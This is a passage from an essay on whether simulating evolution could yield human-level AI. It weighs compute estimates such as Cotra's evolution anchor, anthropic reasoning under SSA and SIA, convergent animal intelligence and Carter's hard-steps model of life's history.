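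Yampolskiy also quotes a calculation by Mahoney that treats copying DNA as computation. There are about 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs each, and they divide about once every 10^6 seconds. Over 3 billion years this makes 10^48 copying operations, or about 10^50 if the steps cells take to read their genes and build proteins are included. Mahoney put the world's computing power at 10^20 operations per second and expected it to grow tenfold every five years, so that it would match the biosphere by about 2080.

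That date is misleading for anyone who wants to re-run evolution. Performing 10^50 operations in 3 billion years requires about 10^33 per second, a speed that Mahoney's trend reaches in roughly 2080. All the world's computers together would then only match the speed of the biosphere, so the re-run would take another 3 billion years. Finishing in one year would require computing to be nine or ten orders of magnitude faster, which would take nearly 50 more years of the same growth.

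Yampolskiy also quotes a higher estimate. If cells were reading all the DNA on Earth at once, they would process about 10^39 bases per second, or roughly 10^56 bases over 3 billion years. These numbers are weak support for the complexity objection because they are counts of chemical events in every bacterium, and nobody has shown that a designer of intelligent machines would have to reproduce those events.

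Ege Erdil started from energy instead, in notes that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at the very low temperature of 3 kelvin this budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduces the figure, because:

- each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures;
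- real systems fall short of the theoretical limit by a factor of 10^4 to 10^5;
- only one part in 100 to 1,000 of the energy went into evolution;
- the Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times more expensive.

He estimates about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total would range from 10^43 FLOP, with all his reductions at their largest, to 10^46, with all of them at their smallest.

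Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a human body. This gives 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, and they propose the smaller figure as a new upper bound. It is five times smaller than Cotra's 10^41, a negligible difference when the estimates are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The figure is also not an upper bound on the computation a simulation would need. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so the energy that reached the Earth might not be enough to simulate the Earth.

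### Bodies and surroundings

A brain's activity depends on what the animal encounters. When a spider approaches a fly, which of the fly's neurons fire depends on the spider's movements, the light and the fly's eyes, so a simulation has to include some version of all these things to work out what the fly's brain does. The neuron counts include none of them. Sempere (2022) makes this objection in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. He reports a remark by Alex Guzey that counting only the neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows in advance how to make them fire correctly without also computing the environment.

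Sempere suggested using two existing programs to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take. A home computer that runs the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a supercomputer that ran a detailed simulation of the atmosphere could perform about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply these speeds by the 10^16 seconds of evolutionary history and get 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. On these figures, simulating the environment would add almost nothing to the 10^41 FLOP.

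But one Minecraft computer cannot simulate a world with 10^21 animals in it. Animals can share a landscape, but each has its own body and senses, and the computation needed to simulate those grows with the number of animals. The evolution anchor allows only 10^4 FLOPS for each animal's brain, and simulating its body and surroundings could take more than that. If every animal needed as much computation as a Minecraft player's computer performs, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the evolution anchor. That is far more than a worm would need, but it shows that the environment could take either a negligible share of the total computation or nearly all of it.

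The computation required rises much further if the simulation has to track individual atoms. A blogger called Meandering Moose, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt also cover, starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other organisms and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom per second is much too low, because atoms interact, so the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. They also point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

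Shulman and Bostrom agree that complete accuracy at this scale would be infeasible, but they doubt that it is necessary. They think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature, though it is disputed whether such a simple world would be enough. They also consider avoiding the simulation by giving the creatures robotic bodies in the real world. The physics would not need to be computed, but the robots would have to live in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

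Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, adds that the search must include a suitable range of brain designs. Simulated creatures can evolve only the kinds of brain that the programmer's code can represent. Evolution explored brains with complicated wiring that could change during an animal's life, and Lin thinks nobody knows how to specify the range of designs it searched. A programmer who left out the necessary kind of design could use 10^41 FLOP without producing intelligence. The neuron counts also cover only one planet, so they would be too low if most planets like ours never produced intelligence.

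### What an engineer could save

A re-run could also skip some large parts of evolution's work. Computers run on electricity, so a simulation wouldn't need to evolve the molecules that supply a cell with energy, and molecular evolution may have used up much of the selection that took place on Earth. However, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count already excludes this work because it starts with nervous systems. It leaves out about three billion years of earlier life and the 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today. Subtracting the computation needed to evolve metabolism from their total would count the same reduction twice.

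Skipping the early stages also carries a risk. Baum argued that some developments relevant to AI happened before there were nervous systems, because the way the genome is organized is a valuable aid to evolutionary search. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) argues that starting with more complex organisms shortens the wait for intelligence but requires more design by hand, which may introduce mistakes. Hannun suggests that the best compromise is to start with a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms, which appeared about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed. His measure of complexity is his own judgment, but his starting point would skip about the same part of history as Shulman and Bostrom's.

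The remaining savings in computation come from a better search. Much of natural selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably been lethal before. It can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even when passing through a worse design would have led to a better one. An engineer who noticed this could temporarily allow more experimentation or set a series of gradually harder tests.

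Tests can also be much shorter than lives. If an insect lives for a month but a one-minute test reveals just as much about its abilities, the engineer cuts the computation by a factor of about 43,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude. But some abilities take a long time to appear. Cotra thinks transformative AI may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and one-minute tests might miss them.

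An engineer who knew in advance which lineage would become intelligent could save even more computation by simulating only that one. The human population before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, so following a single lineage of that size throughout would require only a ten-millionth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons. In practice, the engineer would have to recognize the promising lineage before it became intelligent, and Lenski's bacteria show how hard that can be even when fitness is easy to measure.

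Cotra's report offers another estimate of the savings. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through all possible brains, and the human genome contains only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information, far less than a full description of a brain's connections. Her "genome anchor" is the computation needed to train a model with about that many adjustable numbers. She assumes that the model performs 10^16 FLOPS and that each trial covers about five years of experience. With roughly one trial per adjustable number, as she assumes in a smaller example, training would take about 10^33 FLOP. That is eight orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, and fivefold yearly growth would reach it in about nine years. But Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact code for a brain, because they would have to understand how genes build brains or invent something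 equally good.

### Why the total settles so little

Shulman and Bostrom admit they have no good basis for estimating the savings, which could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all they know. The table shows how many years of fivefold annual growth, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would take to reach the computation needed for a re-run in each case.

| Computation before savings | No savings | 5 orders saved | 10 orders saved | 25 orders saved |
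|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution anchor) | 20 years | 13 years | 6 years | Affordable now |
| 3 × 10^51 FLOP (most detailed neurons) | 35 years | 28 years | 21 years | Affordable now |

A re-run of evolution is already feasible if engineers can reduce the computation by the largest amount estimated, but with no reduction it is out of reach for a very long time, barring extremely optimistic assumptions about growth in computing power. The neuron count can't determine which answer is right, and simulating bodies and surroundings could add back as many orders of magnitude as engineers remove.

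Yampolskiy concludes that re-running evolution would take far more computation than is available or in prospect, and that on some assumptions enough may never be available. He quotes Shulman and Bostrom's warning that the answer depends on how much computation clever search would save, but he doesn't estimate the savings. His conclusion holds for someone who copies natural selection with all its inefficiencies, which a sensible engineer wouldn't do.

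If the evolution anchor could be reduced by 25 orders of magnitude, evolving human-level intelligence would take 10^16 FLOP, or one second on the K computer. People have had that much computing power for many years and have not evolved anything of the kind, so either the possible reduction is smaller or nobody knows how to achieve it. If the starting estimate is 3 × 10^51 FLOP instead, the same reduction would bring the total to about that of the largest training runs, and nobody is known to have used that much computation on artificial evolution. A reduction of that size therefore remains possible, but an optimist who relies on it has to explain how an engineer would achieve it.

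## What our own existence can tell us about evolutionary luck

All of these computing estimates assume that one run of evolution on one planet is enough to produce human-level intelligence, but if the luck objection is right, it is not. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence, whereas in their Non-hard Intelligence scenario most do.

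Chalmers agrees that extraordinary luck is normally a good reason to doubt an explanation. If a theory implied that a friend had won the lottery every week for a year, we would reject the theory. But he accepts that this reasoning doesn't apply to evolution, because anyone who can ask whether evolution was lucky must live where the luck occurred.

### Why every civilization finds success in its past

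If only wealthy people have telephones, a telephone poll will overestimate average wealth, no matter how many people it reaches. LessWrong's *Observation selection effect* uses this example to introduce a similar bias, in which evidence can come only from places where an observer exists.

Suppose there are 10^1003 planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, about a thousand of them produce a civilization, and under Non-hard Intelligence more than half do. In both cases, every civilization that studies its fossils will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, and the other planets have no one to observe that it failed there. We would therefore observe evolution's success on Earth in either case.

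Life on Earth has survived for billions of years and developed from simple replicators into animals with large brains. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that this record, though it makes the rise of intelligence look almost inevitable, gives no support to the idea that life's prospects are generally good. Even if the odds were terrible, we would still find ourselves on a planet where life had lasted long enough to produce us.

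Most other products of evolution don't have this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. A planet can presumably produce a civilization without producing bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see any. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. An engineer therefore can't conclude that sonar and intelligence are about equally difficult just because evolution produced both, since only sonar's existence is evidence that it is easy to evolve.

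The luck objection also requires a big enough universe. If N planets have life and each has a chance p of producing a civilization, the expected number of civilizations is Np. If N were 10^30 and p were one in 10^1000, the chance of even one civilization existing would be about 10^-970, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. A critic who claims luck this extreme therefore has to assume something like 10^1000 planets with life. Some cosmological theories do make the universe infinite, or so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere, but the critic has to rely on one of them. Milder luck, such as one chance in 10^15, would require a far smaller universe.

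### What luck would do to a re-run

If Earth was lucky, a perfect simulation of its early conditions would probably end without intelligence, because it would reproduce the conditions but not the luck. Someone would have to repeat it over vast numbers of simulated planets. If one planet takes 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's evolution anchor, then a success rate of one in ten raises the expected total to only 10^42 FLOP. A rate of one in 10^20 raises it to 10^61, and Hard Intelligence raises it to 10^1041. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no growth in computing could ever supply 10^1041 FLOP.

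Ege Erdil, who made the energy-based estimate of evolution's computation, raises this problem in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The selection effect makes it very hard to rule out that the chance of success on one planet is tiny, and he thinks this threatens to make the whole estimate worthless.

One reply to Erdil is that many short runs are a poor substitute for one long run. Hard steps are required transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. If intelligence depends on several of them, each short run has to complete them all before time runs out, whereas a long run keeps the steps it has already completed. A simulated planet doesn't have to become uninhabitable as a real one eventually does, so its run can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

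Erdil then works out how much this helps. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n, as long as T is short compared with the waiting times. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2^n. From the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilizations, he infers that a planet has about one chance in 10^20 of producing such a civilization in 10 billion years. Bringing the odds to roughly even requires a run about 10^(20/n) times as long:

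| Hard steps | Extra length of the run | Evolution anchor after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 FLOP |

Hanson's own estimate is around ten steps, so luck of one in 10^20 might add only two orders of magnitude. This is a large reduction, but it assumes that an unsuccessful planet would eventually succeed if run for longer. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could be false. The first nervous systems might have a design that cannot be scaled up to human-level intelligence, and they might fill the ecological niches in which a better design could have evolved. Running such a planet for longer would not help, and the engineer would have to start again.

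Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Erdil an adjustment of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the evolution anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP. In his formula, this corresponds to between three and four hard steps. The adjustment depends on the starting odds of one in 10^20, so it doesn't limit how lucky evolution could have been. Erdil points out that in an infinite universe the odds against success could be arbitrarily long. With ten hard steps and odds of one in 10^1000, the run would have to be 10^100 times as long, which would still be infeasible.

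Where the luck occurred also matters. Both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios concern planets that already have life, so luck in the origin of life doesn't count toward Hard Intelligence. But luck in the evolution of complex cells would count, even though programmers don't need cells. Shulman makes the same point about multicellular bodies, which nobody has to design because we already have computers. Hard Intelligence could therefore be true even if human-level AI is fairly easy to build. The luck objection counts against human-level AI only if evolution needed luck to produce something that an engineer would also have to find, such as a brain design that can be extended to human level.

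### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Whether our existence is evidence against Hard Intelligence depends on which rule we use to assign probabilities. The two leading rules for such cases, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), lead to conflicting answers.

According to SSA, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their *reference class*, the group of beings they count themselves among for this purpose. This generalizes a familiar kind of reasoning. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of someone who repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. They choose the slow queue half the time but spend two thirds of their waiting time in it. Bostrom argued similarly that drivers should treat what they see now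 as a random sample from the observations of all drivers.

Under SIA, our existence is also evidence. Other things being equal, we should favor hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" as shorthand for this principle combined with SSA.

Their example, God's Coin Toss, shows how the rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. One person, who knows all this, discovers that her room is among the first ten. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

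Under SSA, she starts at one half, because everyone in her reference class is in the same position whichever way the coin fell. Her room number then counts in favor of heads. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, while after tails only 10 people in 1,000 are. Her new probability for heads is

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99 percent.

Under SIA, she first favors tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people who could be her. Once she learns her room number, only ten people could be her whether the coin landed heads or tails, so she considers the two equally likely.

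| | Probability of heads before she knows her room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Learning her room number multiplies the odds on heads by 100 under both rules. The rules disagree only about what she should believe beforehand, when all she knows is that she exists. When we reason from the bare fact that humans evolved, we are in that earlier position, so the choice of rule matters a lot for the luck objection.

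### SSA and the reference class

Suppose we apply SSA with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class. Every member of this class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether Hard Intelligence or Non-hard Intelligence is true. Observing that we come from such a planet is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses and gives us no reason to favor either. Someone who began with a probability of 50 percent for Hard Intelligence should stay at 50 percent.

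Under SSA, we can't use our existence as evidence that we weren't lucky if the universe is big enough to contain civilizations either way. But SSA doesn't show that we were lucky, so a critic still needs some reason to consider extraordinary luck likely in the first place. A defender of the evolutionary argument needs evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect, such as abilities that evolved several times or the dates of the major steps.

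This result depends on the reference class. Suppose the class included every animal with experiences. Under Hard Intelligence, a random member would have about one chance in 10^1000 of living on a planet with a civilization. Discovering that we belong to a civilization would then be extremely strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. A defender of the evolutionary argument could therefore get the answer they want by choosing a wider class, without adopting SIA.

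A class can also be too narrow. In God's Coin Toss, if the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the discovery leaves the probability of heads at one half. Similarly, if we compared ourselves only with civilizations that had observed sonar, we could learn nothing from observing sonar about how easily it evolves. A rule that discarded evidence this way would be useless for science.

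Shulman proposes a version of SSA he calls "SSA-civs", which treats our planet as a random sample from the planets that have civilizations. This is sensible because crows and octopuses cannot ask how likely intelligence was to evolve. But SSA does not determine which reference class to use, so anyone who uses it to defend the luck objection also has to defend leaving out the other animals.

### Why SIA favors easy evolution

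SIA avoids this problem. Suppose a hypothesis predicts R observers in the reference class, and k of them are in situations that feel exactly like ours. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by R, and SSA then multiplies it by k/R, the fraction of the class in our situation. Together they multiply it by k, whatever the value of R. In practice, we can assign probabilities to the hypotheses in the normal way, multiply each by the number of observers who couldn't tell their situation from ours, and rescale the results so they add up to one.

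If we start by considering the two scenarios equally likely, SIA makes Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because about that many times as many planets would have observers like us if it were true. Even if all our other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than its rival, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, the odds would still be about 10^976 to one in favor of Non-hard Intelligence. A follower of SIA should then be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on it.

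Shulman offers two considerations that make SIA more attractive than this example suggests. In the first, a radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. In the second, everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails before learning their room number. The group loses 10 dollars after heads and wins 1,000 after tails, an average gain of 495 dollars per toss.

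Neither argument settles the matter. People in the directory exist whether or not the show calls them, so getting a call is ordinary evidence, and even SSA gives the same answer if the reference class is everyone in the directory. SIA treats existing as if it were getting a call, but there is no directory of possible people waiting to be created. The betting example shows which policy makes the most money for the group. It supports each person's believing that tails is likely only if a person's beliefs should follow the bets that pay best when everyone makes them, and an opponent of SIA can reject that assumption.

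The main complaint against SIA is that it draws a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Shulman calls it nearly an a priori argument, since it overwhelms most starting opinions almost regardless of the data. Fossils and genomes should affect our view of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, yet under SIA they could hardly change the conclusion about Hard Intelligence. Erdil rejects SIA as unjustifiable for a related reason. He thinks reasoning about our place in the universe should work like any other Bayesian reasoning, in which we start with a prior over what we might have observed and update it on what we do observe.

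SIA also has a notorious problem with infinity. If we give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. In a LessWrong discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, one reader replied that this is a reason to be more careful with infinity, not to give up SIA. But someone who accepts SIA cannot easily leave infinity out of this question. In an infinite universe, both scenarios could contain infinitely many observers like us, so counting them no longer favors either one. To recover the factor of 10^1000, we would need a further rule, such as comparing the number of civilizations in equal volumes of space.

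Rejecting SIA also creates a problem. If we replace the room numbers in God's Coin Toss with people's places in the order of human births, SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument. This argument concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because we would be unusually early if many more people were still to come. Philosophers have repeatedly proposed SIA as a way to avoid this conclusion. Someone who finds it absurd to be as confident about evolution as SIA implies may therefore have to accept the Doomsday Argument or find a third rule.

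Chalmers is "fairly sympathetic" to SIA because he thinks there will be many more intelligent beings if intelligence evolves easily. Someone who fully accepted SIA could immediately dismiss Hard Intelligence, but Chalmers still gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

### The empty sky and simulated observers

SIA counts only observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours, so it does not simply favor the easiest possible evolution. Our species appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, there would be more civilizations in total but fewer that arose as late as ours. SIA therefore seems to favor an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

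We also see no sign of aliens. If civilizations were common and some spread between the stars, one might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve, or at least made itself visible. Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. The filter could come before intelligence, which would make intelligence rare, or after it, if interstellar travel is practically impossible or civilizations almost always destroy themselves first.

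SIA strongly favors a filter that comes after intelligence evolves, because many civilizations can then exist and each see an empty sky. Suppose we give a late filter a probability of only 0.1 percent, but it predicts a million times as many observers like us as the alternative. SIA raises its probability to about 99.9 percent. This defends the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but it may weaken the case for predicting powerful AI. Shulman and Bostrom report an argument by Katja Grace that advanced AI should be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. If so, the empty sky combined with SIA is a reason to doubt that anyone develops such AI.

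All of this assumes that we are not living in a simulation, and SIA makes that assumption harder to defend. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, then simulated people with our observations might greatly outnumber people in the unsimulated world. Without SIA, we could reply that one of the argument's assumptions is probably false. But SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers like us, so it turns even a small initial probability that the assumptions hold into near certainty that we are simulated. The age of our planet and the emptiness of the galaxy might then be features of the simulation, and poor evidence about how often intelligence evolves outside it.

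Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this makes Grace's worry largely irrelevant. It also favors AI being feasible, since advanced AI would help a civilization create enormous simulated populations. But it weakens the conclusions we can draw about evolution from SIA. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, making intelligence even easier to evolve adds few simulated observers. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence evolving several orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

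Even someone who fully accepts SIA, and so can dismiss odds of one in 10^1000, cannot assume that a single re-run of evolution would be enough. If a civilization can spread through its galaxy, one civilization per galaxy might be enough to use most of the resources. Our galaxy has at least 10^11 stars, so if each had one planet with life, the chance of a civilization evolving on any given planet could be as low as one in 10^11. Repeating evolution until it succeeded would then raise the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^52 FLOP, which would take about 16 more years to reach if computing grew fivefold each year.

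## Evidence from convergent evolution and the timing of life's history

Anyone who rejects SIA has to answer the luck objection with biological evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors suggests that evolution didn't need luck for much of the route to human intelligence. Many who have studied the dates of the major steps in our ancestry conclude that intelligence is rare, but the same dates limit how many lucky steps there can have been.

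### Clever animals outside our ancestry

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that another lineage did too. People would exist to study octopuses whether or not octopuses were clever. Convergent evolution of an ability that our ancestors needed is therefore ordinary evidence about how hard it is to evolve, just as the existence of sonar in animals is evidence that sonar isn't very hard to evolve.

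Shulman and Bostrom draw their evidence for convergent evolution mainly from three groups of animals. They date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago, and elephants seem comparable to the great apes in tool use, number sense and recognizing themselves in mirrors.

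The octopus is the most useful of these cases because the ancestor it shares with us had so little brain to pass on. Elephants and humans both inherited a mammal's brain, so elephants are evidence only of what happened after that brain existed.

A single repeat can be strong evidence that an ability is not extremely hard to evolve. Suppose an ability takes a trillion years to evolve on average. If civilizations require it, we will find it in our own ancestry however unlikely it was, but the chance that it evolved a second time on Earth in a period of 500 million years would be only about 1 in 2,000. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) accept this reasoning in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, even though they think intelligence is extremely improbable. They say that a second independent case of any transition would rule out its being exceptionally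 unlikely, and give the example of multicellular life, which seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is the best-known defender of convergence as an answer to Gould's thought experiment of replaying life's tape. He expects lineages to keep arriving at the same solutions, and eyes are a standard example. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led Ernst Mayr to call their evolution "not at all improbable".

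Mayr was less optimistic about human intelligence. In a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, he pointed out that only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. Sagan replied that if there are enough possible paths to intelligence, the total probability can be high even when each path is unlikely. Mayr's figure is also a poor measure of the odds, because most of those species, such as beetles, were never in a position to take the last step to human intelligence. Their failure to evolve it tells us very little about how hard that step would be for a clever ape.

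### What the common ancestors already had

Eyes also show how convergence can mislead. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies are built very differently, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, such as PAX6. Their common ancestor already had both. Eyes evolved many times, but each time from some of the same parts, so their repeated evolution doesn't show how much luck it took to get those parts.

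The same could be true of intelligence. Octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom count among the features that evolved only once. If the first neurons were a one-in-10^1000 accident, every clever animal on Earth would have benefited from it. The lucky feature could also be an obscure genetic mechanism in their wormlike common ancestor that made large brains possible hundreds of millions of years later. Shulman suggests that the ancestor's brain architecture may have been unusually easy to extend, and that we see it only because planets where brains were harder to extend have no observers.

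All the lineages also evolved on the same planet, so comparing them can't reveal whether Earth's geology or its position in the Solar System was unusually favorable. This hardly matters for AI, because a programmer doesn't need a planet with the right geology. Modeling neurons accurately is a more serious concern. Computer models predict the behavior of single neurons impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom accept that the models might still miss something subtle that intelligence depends on.

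### The gap between crows and people

Convergence also gives no direct evidence about the final steps to human-level intelligence, because no other living animal has reached it. A crow's brain might work in a way that can't be scaled up. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If crow intelligence is like that, we can infer little about human-level AI from how easily it evolved.

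The first species to build a civilization may prevent others from doing so, which could explain the lack of a second human-level species even if the last part is not hard. Humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Mills and colleagues add that modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals, another species with humanlike intelligence, to extinction. Conway Morris calls this kind of advantage "incumbency".

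Incumbency explains why no rival has appeared since humans did, and the selection effect explains why no other species reached human-level intelligence before us. If a lineage of dinosaurs had founded a lasting civilization, they would be asking this question instead of us. We should therefore expect to find ourselves without rivals or predecessors even if human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from something like a crow. Their absence doesn't support the luck objection, but it doesn't count against it either.

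The evidence from animals doesn't rule out luck at two points in evolution. Luck may have been needed early, to produce the nervous system that all these animals inherited, or late, to turn a clever animal into a human. The timing of events in life's history bears on both.

### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and he took the Sun's lifetime to be about 10 billion years. The time evolution usually takes to produce intelligent observers depends on biology, and a star's lifetime depends on physics, so there was no obvious reason for the two to be within a factor of about two of each other.

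Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution usually takes to produce intelligent life. If it usually takes far less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because as far as we knew beforehand, the usual time could have been almost anything. If it usually takes far longer, intelligent life never appears on nearly all planets. Where it does appear, it must do so before the star dies, so its members should expect to have arrived late, as we did. Carter concluded that the third possibility was the most likely, and that intelligent life is therefore very rare.

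This is a much better argument for luck than the observation that we might have been lucky, because it gives a reason to think we were. But critics can attack two of its premises, that we should start with no idea how long evolution usually takes, even to within many orders of magnitude, and that nothing delayed evolution.

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter distinguishes several hypotheses about where the luck occurred. Under "A-plus", intelligent life arises wherever it can. Under "A-minus", primitive life arises easily, but intelligence requires one or more further steps that are improbable. Under "B", the origin of life was itself an improbable step. If it was the only improbable step, Carter's conclusion that intelligent life is rare would be true, but the luck objection to AI would still fail.

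### The mathematics of hard steps

In Carter's simple model of his argument, intelligence requires n hard steps that have to happen in order. Once a step becomes possible, it has the same small chance of happening each year. If the average wait for a step is b, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time t is about t/b.

With two steps, the chance that both would happen within t is about (t/b₁) × (t/b₂), but they come in the right order in only half of those cases. With n steps, only one ordering in n! is right (n! is 1 × 2 × … × n), so the chance of finishing by time t is about

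t^n / (n! × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ).

Most planets fail, and we can only be on one that succeeded. If T is the length of time for which the planet is habitable, we need to divide the chance of finishing by t by the chance of finishing by T. Everything cancels except

(t/T)^n.

This is the probability that a successful planet finished by time t. To get the average time left over, we add up this probability over the whole window:

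∫ (t/T)^n dt from 0 to T = T/(n+1).

The average waits b₁ to bₙ no longer appear. On successful planets, the times of the steps look like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. They divide the line into n+1 gaps with the same average length, and the last gap is the time left over. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other of 10 trillion. Only about 1 such planet in 80,000 succeeds. But on those that do, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, and about 1.7 billion are left at the end.

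Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, shows that the time remaining on Earth should follow a similar distribution to the durations of the hard steps. In his lock-picking example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two easiest take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual averages. The third takes 0.20 hours, the last two take 0.24 each, and 0.24 hours are left over. Even if the hardest lock normally took a million years, its average time in successful attempts would barely change.

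So we can estimate from the dates how many hard steps there were, but we can learn almost nothing about how hard they were. The record would look nearly the same whether the odds were one in a thousand or one in 10^1000.

### How many hard steps fit into Earth's history

Carter expected the Earth to stay habitable for about as long as the Sun lasts, which is several billion more years, and this suggested only one or two hard steps. More recent climate models predict that complex life can survive for only about another billion years, because the Sun is getting brighter. Carter's model predicts more hard steps when less time is left.

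Hanson assumed that 1.1 billion years remain. If the whole habitable period is 5.5 billion years, intelligence arrived after 4.4 billion, or 80 percent of it. The chance that a successful planet would finish this early is 0.8^n.

| Hard steps | Average time left over | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
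| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 0.00000002% |

Four steps fit best, and Watson (2008) also gives four as a best guess. Carter's later estimate was five or six. Shulman and Bostrom use Hanson's 21 percent for seven steps to suggest that there were fewer than eight. That conclusion is too strong, because events with a 21 percent chance are common, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 12 steps remain within a 95 percent confidence interval. The 21 percent is also sensitive to the dates. Shulman and Bostrom elsewhere say that evolution took 4 billion years out of 5.5 billion, and those dates would lower the figure to 11 percent.

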